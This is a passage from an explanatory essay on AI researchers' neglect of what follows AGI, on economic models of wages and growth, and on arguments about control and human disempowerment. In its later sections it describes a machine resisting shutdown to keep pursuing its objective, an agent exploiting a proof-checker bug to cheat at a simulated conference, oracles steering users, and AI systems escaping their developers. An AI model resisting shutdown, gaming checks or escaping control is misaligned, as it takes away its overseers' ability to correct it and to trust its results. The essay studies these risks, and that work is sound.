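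The dilemma does not favour waiting either. Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to change, so that people could correct mistakes when they discovered them. Casper and colleagues warn that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get, and that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights made it easier for engineers to disregard safety warnings.

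### Russell's charge of denial

Russell's own explanation in *Human Compatible* is less charitable. He wrote that the great minds of the day, whom he had expected to weigh the risks of superintelligence and look for solutions, had put much of their effort into "various forms of denial". He had heard AI researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will. Others told him that people could always switch the machine off. Russell answered that a superintelligent system would foresee this and prevent it, since it could not achieve its objective once it was off.

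Russell was most surprised by a 2016 report from AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford. Its panel of researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell found no argument or evidence for this, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to unite in defense of the field when outsiders seem to be attacking it.

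Russell's examples show that prominent people made bad arguments, but not why they made them. He complained that Etzioni had attacked the motives of people who worry about AI by attributing their concern to fear of the unknown. Russell's charge of tribalism is also about motives, although he answers the arguments as well.

Denial does not appear to be widespread among researchers, since neither the AI Impacts surveys nor Michie's 1972 poll found that most of them put the risk close to zero. People at the companies now acknowledge the danger openly. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero". Anthropic's head of alignment endorsed part of Coxon's statement and, according to Fortune, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These people accept the danger and keep working, so denial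 does not explain their conduct.

### Present harms and hypothetical success

Some critics think the field already gives too much attention to hypothetical success. O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI safety research has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate harms that fall unequally on different groups. On this view, Russell's question draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already hurting. Strauss and colleagues cite the lawsuits Character.ai faces over allegations that its chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and the nearly 30 copyright suits AI developers were fighting by 2025. Over the same years, the companies' research shifted toward alignment and testing and away from bias.

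In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) accuses big AI companies of stressing the dangers of AI to block free open-source models that compete with theirs. He wants governments to limit harmful applications and leave the development of AI alone. This policy would deal with a fraudulent chatbot but not with a system that escapes from its developer before anyone has put it to use, as some did in the summer of 2026.

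The claim that one subject displaces another holds only if the same people and money would otherwise have gone to present harms. The few conference papers on policy, strategy and forecasting can't have diverted much of either. Technical safety could more plausibly have done so because it has grown so much, and the decline of bias research at the companies is some evidence for the critics' view. But alignment training also improves products, so the companies may have moved into it for commercial reasons. Across AI research as a whole, the share of work on society did not clearly fall while safety research was growing.

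Individuals don't seem to choose between the two concerns either. The researchers who gave AI Impacts alarming estimates of extinction risk also ranked false information as the most concerning scenario. Much of the analysis of what would follow success in AI is about wages and political power, the kinds of unequal effects the critics want people to study. The critics' argument may be stronger for politics than for research, because a legislature can pass only a few AI laws in a session and a dramatic threat can crowd out an ordinary one.

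### Which explanations hold up best

The best-supported explanation is that researchers are rewarded for publications and measurable results. It fits the growth of technical safety research, the near absence of analysis of what would follow success, and the way authors at ICLR behaved when scores were at stake. The division of moral labour is the second-best supported explanation, because researchers and engineers have described it themselves. However, two thirds of the researchers in the University College London survey thought that creators should answer for their systems' effects.

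Competition comes third. It probably best explains what the leading companies do, but it explains little about universities or the decades before the race began. The difficulty of foreseeing effects ranks fourth because it is real but easier to reduce than many researchers assume. Industry's hold comes fifth. It helps explain which topics researchers choose, but the neglect began earlier. Caution after the AI winters and the view that the question is premature probably mattered more before 2015 than they do now. Denial comes last as an explanation of most researchers' priorities, though it may apply to some prominent ones.

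The explanations based on rewards and on the division of moral labour are hard to tell apart, because people who gain nothing by thinking about consequences will find it convenient to believe that somebody else should do it. Stanford's review doesn't separate them, since it put money at stake and also told researchers that the effects of their work were their responsibility. A conference could separate them better by offering prizes or extra pages for good analysis of consequences, while keeping that analysis optional. If many researchers took up the offer, a lack of rewards would look like the main obstacle.

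Competition and industry's hold on research are just as hard to separate, because the competing companies also own the computers and employ many of the researchers. Denial is difficult to distinguish from an honest belief that the question is premature, since both lead a person to say that there is nothing to worry about yet. The person's actions when the evidence changes are a better guide to which it is than anything they said beforehand.

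## Economic models and measurements of a world with advanced AI

In his 2022 essay, Russell did some of the economics of success himself. He supposed that general-purpose AI gives everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States, a level he admitted choosing somewhat arbitrarily. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain of $674 trillion. To turn an endless stream of yearly gains into a single sum, economists count later gains for less. At a discount rate of 5%, $105 next year is worth $100 today, and a constant stream that never ends is worth the yearly amount divided by the rate:

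$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion

If the change takes ten years to phase in, Russell's figure falls to $9.4 quadrillion, and if it takes twenty, to $6.8 quadrillion. Without a phase-in, the figure would be $22.5 quadrillion at a 3% discount rate and $6.7 quadrillion at 10%. All of these are far more than anyone invests in AI, which was his point.

Russell's total does not depend on how the money is distributed. He imagined everyone reaching the same standard of living, but the total would be the same if a thousand people received the whole $674 trillion. He warned that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that land and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive, but he did not adjust the total for either. He also did not subtract the cost of the machines.

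According to Russell, the last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, an average of about 1.2% a year. Another tenfold rise in twenty years would require growth of about 12% a year. Economists have modeled whether an economy could grow that fast and what would happen to wages if it did.

### Work as a collection of tasks

Most of these models divide work into tasks. A lawyer searches for precedents, drafts letters and calms clients, and a machine may be able to do some of these and not others. Two economists, Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into much smaller steps and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each one. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. For a single task,

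*y* = *k* + *ℓ* if machines can do it, and *y* = *ℓ* if they can't,

where *y* is the amount of the task completed, *k* is the capital used on it (computers, robots, factories) and *ℓ* is the labour. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one only partly makes up for less of another, much as a restaurant with extra cooks still needs waiters. A number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5 in their simulations, and for that value their equations simplify to

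*Y* = *A* ÷ [*Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²/*L*]

*w* = [(1 − *Φ*)*Y*/*L*]² ÷ *A*

Here *Y* is total output, *w* the wage, *K* all the capital, *L* all the labour, *A* the general level of productivity and *Φ* the share of tasks that machines can do. The equations apply as long as labour is scarce, meaning that *K*/*L* is greater than *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*). Otherwise, some people have to work alongside machines on tasks that machines can do equally well, so output is *A*(*K* + *L*) and a unit of labour earns *A*, the same as a unit of capital.

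The table shows the equations' results for an economy with ten units of capital, one unit of labour and *A* = 1. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation helps workers a great deal at first. Plentiful machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the others, which become more valuable because the economy still needs them. But once about 70% of tasks are automated, too many people compete for too few tasks. Wages fall by three quarters between 70% and 90% automation, while output keeps rising.

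### When wages rise and when they collapse

The table keeps capital fixed, but higher returns would lead firms to build more machines, which makes labour scarce again and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. When machines can do nearly everything, capital in their model grows in the long run at the rate

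*G* = (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) ÷ *η*

where *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year and *η* measures people's reluctance to postpone consumption. With the values Korinek and Suh use (*A* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.04, *δ* = 0.1 and *η* = 2), *G* is 18% a year.

Suppose some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and let *a* be the percentage of these remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The long-run result depends on how *a* compares with *G*:

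- If *a* is at most (1 − *σ*)*G*, here 9%, wages grow by *a*/(1 − *σ*) a year.
- If *a* is between 9% and 18%, wages grow by (*G* − *a*)/*σ* a year.
- If *a* is above 18%, wages fall to *A* and stay there.

Automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes wages grow by 2%, and automating 9% makes them grow by 18%. But automating 17% makes them grow by only 2%, because capital can hardly grow fast enough to match the automation.

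If machines eventually learn every task, wages fall to *A* however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated both possibilities, with the following results.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
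| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Their starting values give a wage of about 1.4, so a collapse to 0.5 is a cut of nearly two thirds. Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both AGI scenarios, which would produce Russell's tenfold increase in about fourteen years. That increase and a collapse in wages could therefore both happen in the same economy.

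These are illustrations of what follows from the assumptions, not forecasts. The 20 and 5 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in 2023. In Korinek's shorter account in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the outcome depends on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI progresses. Economists can track AI's progress, but nobody has measured the complexity of human tasks. Whether the list of those tasks has an end determines whether wages rise forever or collapse. Korinek and Suh's argument for an end is that the brain's computing power is finite. They also point out that a society might refuse to automate certain work, such as that of priests and judges, and that enough such jobs could keep wages growing.

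If production in the model also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. In a simulation where this resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. In the model's AGI scenario, slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but the economy gives up a growing share of its output. If the model's workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most people's labour loses its value.

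### Restrepo on wages after AGI

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reached a more cheerful conclusion about wages and an even starker one about the labour share. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with enough computing power, or compute. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work and everyone has the same skill, output becomes

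*Y* = *b*(*Q* + *cH*)

where *b* is the output from one unit of compute, *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the number of workers and *c* is the compute it would take to replace one of them. Labour and compute are now simply added together. A worker saves the economy *c* units of compute and so earns *bc*. The labour share is

*cH* ÷ (*Q* + *cH*)

Suppose all workers together are worth 100 units of compute. When the economy has 100 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. If compute grows to 9,900 units, their share falls to 1%, although each worker earns the same amount as before.

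Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that workers as a group don't end up poorer. Some workers could always leave, set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before AGI arrived. If the AGI economy paid them less than that, moving them into the zone would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before.

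Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's. He compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages never fall below *A*, which is what people would earn with no help from machines. This is why the first and last rows of the earlier table both have a wage of 1.0. Today's workers earn far more than they could without machines, and people who moved to a zone without AGI would still want tractors, land and electricity. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to make more of them available. His theorem therefore guarantees a minimum only for workers' total wages, and that minimum may be well below what they earn now.

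How pay changes over time also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, each worker's pay changes gradually, but if it is algorithms, pay can drop suddenly when someone discovers how to automate the last of a worker's tasks that machines couldn't do.

To estimate how small the labour share could become, Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and the long-run limit on computing at 10⁵⁴. All the brains on Earth together would be a tiny fraction of that limit. But he puts the world's present computing capacity at only about 10²¹, from a 2023 estimate. Eight billion brains, at the lower figure, have about 80,000 times that capacity (8 × 10²⁵). His results describe an economy with abundant compute, which on these numbers is still a long way off.

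The models also differ in how fast growth could get. When AI does the science as well, Restrepo's economy grows at a steady rate set by the growth of compute, while Korinek and Suh's can reach infinite output in finite time. This is because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, whereas Korinek and Suh let a richer economy invest more in the machines that do research. Infinite output is impossible, so something outside their equations would have to limit growth. In *Discussion* (2025), the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, since this makes a rigorous argument about its effects possible. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

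### Acemoglu's small number

The best-known sceptical estimate also comes from a task model. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, asked what AI would do to productivity over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving in them. The calculation in the May 2024 version is

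0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy turns all its inputs into output. He uses four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI, the share of those that would be profitable to automate, the average saving in labour costs, and labour's share of costs. From these he calculates a rise of 0.66% in a decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments behind the figure for labour savings tested easy tasks, where success is simple to judge.

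The French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and disputed the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's part of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's best objection is to the 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision alone and applies only if the cost of using AI never falls. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate the profitable share would reach about half within ten years. Their 60% for exposed tasks is less well supported, although it accounts for more of the gap than any other input. It comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, and they had to assume that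 a share of tasks is about the same as a share of the economy. For the third input, they added an experiment on programmers that Acemoglu had set aside. They found that the formula gives between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on which studies one trusts.

They also tried a simpler method, comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points if its effect matched that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matched that of computers in the United States around 2000. This method avoids the disputed inputs but assumes that AI resembles the chosen technology.

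Later estimates are mostly higher than Acemoglu's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used newer figures in his framework and estimated a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about twice his result but still small. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his figure with Anthropic's estimates of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, which also use Hulten's theorem. Anthropic has the best data on how people use Claude, but it also benefits from a high estimate. Haskel and Corrado cite projections for growth in output per worker that range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

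*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the arithmetic is simple but objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while leaving out the most important ones, among them faster research. This objection is stronger than any dispute about the inputs, because no inputs could make the formula produce Russell's tenfold rise. The formula measures only the savings from doing today's tasks more cheaply. Even if machines could do every task, it were always profitable and labour costs fell to zero, the four numbers would multiply to at most 57%. The formula is therefore reasonable for estimating the effects of existing AI over the next ten years, but not the effects of general-purpose AI.

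Acemoglu would probably accept part of this. In Fortune (2024) he conceded that AI might come to do far more than the 4.6% of tasks his first two numbers imply, but he doubted that anything close to machines doing everything people can was "even remotely possible". AI systems have since improved a great deal, and many now work as agents that carry out long series of steps. According to Digital Today, he said in May 2026 that his view had not changed much, although he named agents as a development to watch. A month later he told Fortune (2026) that automation could bring big productivity gains, but less easily than people presume. He thought the better route was AI that lets workers do things they could not do before. So he disagrees with Korinek and Suh mainly about whether AGI is coming soon, and his multiplication doesn't settle that.

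### How much risk is growth worth?

None of these calculations includes the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. Charles Jones of Stanford put growth and extinction into one model in "The A.I. Dilemma", a 2024 paper. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year it is in use. Society can stop using it at any time, keep the gains and avoid further risk. It should continue as long as

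*g* > *m* × *v*

where *g* is the yearly growth in consumption, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction and *v* is the value of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put *v* at about 6 for Americans today. Another year of AI is then worth 10% of a year's consumption and costs 1% of six years' worth, or 6%, so society should go ahead.

As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so *v* rises. Society should stop running AI when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If that value is inversely proportional to consumption (logarithmic utility), the best plan is to run AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies in that time. If the value is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, the best plan is to stop after about four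 and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction.

Both assumptions are common in economics, and they lead to opposite advice, so the model can't settle what a government should do. It does show that the decision depends heavily on how much people would still gain from becoming much richer, which they rarely discuss when they argue about AI. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because the risk and the benefit would then both be measured in lives. The 1% is an assumption, and the model ignores the generations who would never be born. It also assumes that society has a working stop button, which Russell and Wiener doubted. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) mentions a related model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that adopting a transformative technology gradually can be best when its harms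 are uncertain.

### Sharing the income

If the labour share falls towards zero, so does the revenue from taxing wages. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of it in tax, which brings in 18% of national income. If their share drops to 10%, the same tax rate brings in 3%. A tax of about 17% on the other 90% of national income would make up the difference. That rate is fairly low, but owners of capital can move it abroad more easily than workers can move, and taxing it discourages investment.

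Korinek and Benjamin Lockwood suggest in "Public Finance in the Age of AI" (2025) that governments could first rely more on consumption taxes, which people who live off capital pay whenever they spend. These taxes would stop working if AI systems came to use most of what the economy produces to build more AI, leaving human consumption as a small part of the total. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow for later.

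Restrepo mentions two ways to pass the money on: redistribute it as a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out what it earns. Alaska does something similar with oil, investing part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend. But the oil was already in the ground, whereas somebody has to pay for data centres and replace the chips every few years. A government that wants to own compute must buy it, build it or take shares in companies that do, preferably before share prices rise too far.

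Citizens would receive dividends as owners, so a government may find them harder to abolish than tax-funded payments. Both approaches depend on people keeping enough political influence to insist on their share once employers no longer need them. Both also operate within one country, whereas Russell's estimate assumed a rich-country living standard for everyone on Earth. A country with no data centres or AI companies would have little to tax or own. Economists have models of what happens to wages under AGI, but no comparable account of why the countries that own the machines would share the proceeds with other countries.

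### What remains unstudied, and whether growth is the right goal

In September 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published "A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI", which sets out nine challenges for economists: growth, innovation, the distribution of income, the concentration of decision-making power, relations between national economies, the flow of information, safety risks, human well-being and the transition itself. The models above deal mainly with the first three, and with the transition only in simplified form. Korinek and Suh, for instance, assume one typical household that owns both the labour and the capital, so it gains more in returns on capital than it loses in wages. Real households that own no capital would have no such gain to offset their lost wages.

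This agenda also somewhat weakens the argument that AI researchers can leave the consequences of success to specialists. Economists are studying those consequences, but the agenda lists questions they have not yet answered.

Ruan, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, argues that the literature has a deeper gap. Economists generally judge AI by its effect on output, productivity or income, but these could diverge from people's well-being once intelligence is cheap. A digital service that benefits millions may be nearly free and so barely count towards national income, while an AI system may be very good at satisfying wants it created itself. Ruan proposes judging progress by people's lasting ability to live well, including their health, relationships and control over their own lives. She deliberately leaves out equations, so her theory does not yet provide a way to compare policies that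 help different people.

A more radical criticism is that growth itself is the wrong goal. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy that pursues endless growth will produce AI that serves growth instead of people. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that richer countries should aim for well-being within environmental limits. Its supporters cite the close link between output and the use of energy and materials, evidence that extra income adds little to well-being once people have enough, and growth rates that are already declining in rich countries.

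O'Neill and colleagues' strongest argument is environmental. AI could make factories far more efficient, but people tend to respond to efficiency by producing and consuming more, which economists call the rebound effect. O'Neill and colleagues think explosive growth would outweigh any savings, and they want caps on resource use to prevent this. They also favour a wealth tax and a basic income if AI causes mass unemployment. They are less convincing when they claim that developing AGI in a growing economy would mean training it to pursue growth. Companies train models on text and on people's ratings of the models' answers. A company's wish for revenue affects which products it builds, but it doesn't become the model's own goal. The post-growth case is also about wealthy nations, whereas much of the gain Russell calculates would go to people who are poor now. But Russell assumes the planet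 can supply the tenfold rise in output he sets as a target, and O'Neill and colleagues are right to question that.

They also explain why forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so widely. AI researchers tend to assume that AGI will arrive, while most economists don't, and the low estimates are based only on what existing AI systems could do.

### Measurements from 2026

Economists can now compare some of these ideas with data. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their study of young American workers under a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits the task model, since beginners often do the well-defined tasks that a machine can learn first, while older colleagues supply judgement that is harder to automate.

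Someone whom a software company doesn't hire may find a job elsewhere, perhaps for less money, so a 19% gap in some jobs does not mean that 19% of young people are out of work. AI may also not be the only cause of the gap, because the same industries hired heavily during the pandemic and have cut back since. According to Digital Today, Acemoglu pointed out in May that studies had yet to show a clear effect of AI on employment rates or layoffs. Research that Ruan reviews is similarly mixed. In one study, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, workers took up chatbots quickly but their earnings and hours hardly changed.

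In software, large gains in one task have brought much smaller gains overall. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. Suppose coding takes 36% of a project's time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%. The other 64% takes as long as before, so the team finishes projects only 1.3 times as fast. The real figures may have come about differently, but a 30% gain is about what one would expect if coding were roughly a third of the work.

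*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of such evidence, reports gains mostly in studies of particular tasks and firms. He thinks it is too early for the newest AI agents to show up in the data. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that American labour productivity had risen 1.9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend in the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. That is more than Acemoglu's formula predicts from AI alone, but other changes since the pandemic could explain it, and a few years of productivity data are often misleading.

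Economists can use data like these to test Acemoglu's forecast directly, because it covers a particular decade and the kinds of AI that firms already use. If productivity growth stays several tenths of a percentage point higher into the 2030s and economists can trace the increase to AI, his forecast was wrong. They can also use the data to test the first steps of the task models, such as whether people move to tasks that machines can't do and whether those tasks become better paid.

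The same data are much less useful for telling which long-run outcome the economy is heading toward. Wages rise at first in both Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario and their business-as-usual scenario, so several years of rising wages would be compatible with either. A fall in wages wouldn't settle the matter, because wages also fall in the bout-of-automation scenario and then recover. The scenarios differ in whether some human tasks will always be beyond machines, which payroll records can't show. Based on Restrepo's model, economists could track how a worker's pay compares with the cost of the compute that would replace them. While pay in an essential job is far above that cost, either machines still can't do the work or firms lack the compute to use them widely. If the gap closed in one occupation after another and workers had no better jobs to move to, the economy would be approaching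 the conditions the model describes.

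## Arguments about control, power and human purpose

Most of the economic models assume that machines do as people tell them and that governments keep enforcing property rights. Other writers have asked whether these assumptions would hold. In 2022 Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone reviewed their work in "A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI" and picked out the effects on society that might matter for many generations. They included effects that could change the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction, fix some important feature of the world in place for a very long time, or make the world lastingly better or worse in some other way.

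They sorted these effects into five areas: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, how people find out what is true, and the values that guide humanity. They considered both benefits and harms. For example, AI might help rival states write agreements that each can trust, but it might also help one of them find the other's hidden nuclear launchers, which would make striking first more tempting. They concluded that many of these effects don't require general-purpose AI.

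Clarke and Whittlestone were looking for effects on the far future, so they had no separate area for what people would do with their days if nobody needed their work, though others have written about that at length. Their review also shows only which effects people have described, and a danger can be widely discussed without being likely.

### Machines with fixed objectives

Turing expected machines to take control but did not explain how. Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which researchers judge a machine's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to serve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine works out how to reach it. His argument has five steps:

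1. The machine pursues the objective people gave it, and nothing else counts.
2. Outside an artificial setting such as the game of Go, people can't state everything they care about completely and correctly.
3. A capable machine finds ways to reach the stated objective that its designers never considered, including ways that sacrifice whatever they left out.
4. The machine can't reach its objective if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
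5. If the machine is more capable than people, it will probably succeed.

Suppose a city tells such a machine to reduce road deaths to zero. The surest method is to close the roads. Officials would overrule a weak machine, but a much stronger one would expect this and might act first to prevent it. In Wiener's earlier example of a bottle factory, a badly stated goal ruins the owner. Russell adds that the machine has a reason to resist correction, even if it is not conscious and has no goals of its own. He compares people who give a machine such a goal to someone granted three wishes by a genie, who always uses the third to undo the first two.

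Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, among those who doubt that AI systems will gain power. LeCun has argued that people's desire to dominate came from evolution and that a machine would not acquire it just by being intelligent. This is a good reply to science fiction, but it does not answer Russell's argument, in which a machine resists being switched off only because that would interfere with its task.

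Russell's argument depends on the machine planning far enough ahead to identify the off switch as an obstacle, and developers could choose not to build such machines. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss "oracles", which answer questions and pursue no goals of their own, and "myopic" systems, which optimise only for the near future. They expect commercial pressure to favour autonomous systems anyway, because human supervision is slow and expensive. Even an oracle built only to predict accurately would have some incentive to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers.

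A newer objection is that Russell's picture of a machine that maximises a given formula no longer fits the leading systems. Language models infer much of what people leave unsaid, so users may not need to state their objectives completely. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the cheapest flight doesn't have to add that she would rather avoid a two-night layover.

But developers still train and test these models with automatic scores, and a score can be wrong in the same way as a stated objective. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents then pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Russell would predict the cheating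 but would find the boycott harder to explain, because agents that cared only about the score would have had no reason to protest.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to build machines that pursue people's objectives without being certain what those are. In what he calls an assistance game, the machine's only job is to bring about what a person wants, which only she knows. The machine starts with an estimate and improves it by observing her choices, her requests and even what she leaves undone.

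Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in a 2017 paper why this uncertainty might make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a machine is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 8. It has three options:

- Carry out the plan at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

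Letting her decide is best, because she will stop the plan only if it would hurt her.

The calculation assumes the owner never makes a mistake. If she judges correctly with probability *p*, letting her decide is worth 6*p* − 3.2(1 − *p*), which is less than 2.8 when *p* is below about 65%. A machine that estimated *p* to be lower than that would serve her better, by her own standards, if it ignored her. A machine already certain that the plan was good would also gain nothing by asking her. The protection is therefore weakest when the machine is confident, and its confidence may be mistaken. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programmer's error in setting up such a machine can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

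Russell himself lists several unsolved problems. One is that people's actions are a poor guide to what they want. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she had wanted to lose. Another is that when a decision affects many people, the machine has to weigh their wishes against one another, including those of people who want others to suffer or want to have more than their neighbours.

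People's preferences also change, so a machine has to decide whether to serve the preferences a person has today or the ones she will have in ten years. It might gradually lead people to want things that are easier to provide. Russell points out that culture and propaganda already do this for those in power. A machine that did it could score perfectly in the assistance game, since its owner would sincerely say she had what she wanted.

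The remedy is also still mostly theoretical. Russell thought researchers would have to rebuild each branch of AI without the assumption of a known objective. Genewein and colleagues mention other theoretical ways to make machines accept interruption, but say turning these into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems is still an open problem.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In Russell's argument, people lose control because a machine pursues something they did not want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no machine ever rebelled. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People influence these systems partly by deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. The rest of their influence comes from the systems' need for human work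 and thought, and is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. If AI takes over the work and wages shrink, companies and AI systems will account for more of the spending. More land and electricity might then go to data centres and less to homes, because data centres can pay more.

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. Revenue from AI companies could have the same effect everywhere. Automated security forces would also remove a check on rulers, who now need soldiers and police officers willing to obey them. Some regimes have fallen when their troops refused to fire on a crowd.

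Culture has always depended on people to tell stories, teach children and pass on beliefs, and a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them. AI systems could come to write and recommend most of what people read and watch, and might also become many people's main companions. Ideas could then spread because they hold people's attention or suit the systems that distribute them, even if they do people no good.

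Each change makes the others harder to resist. If AI companies become a country's biggest taxpayers, the government has a reason to pass laws that help them automate more jobs, and people without jobs have less money to support parties that would object. If AI systems also produce most of the news and entertainment, handing decisions to AI may come to seem normal, and fewer voters will complain. A country that tried to stay out would also be at a disadvantage against its competitors. Genewein and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe's argument that states which adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse lose influence, regardless of how the technology affects human welfare.

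Kulveit and colleagues also presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at ICML, so at least some analysis of what happens after AI research succeeds has appeared at a leading machine learning conference.

### Would people notice and resist?

Some critics think ownership would protect people even without jobs. Citizens could hold shares in the whole economy, and governments could tax AI and distribute the money. But most people own few shares, and a share has value only while a state enforces its owner's rights. By the same argument, a state that no longer needs its citizens would have less reason to protect their property.

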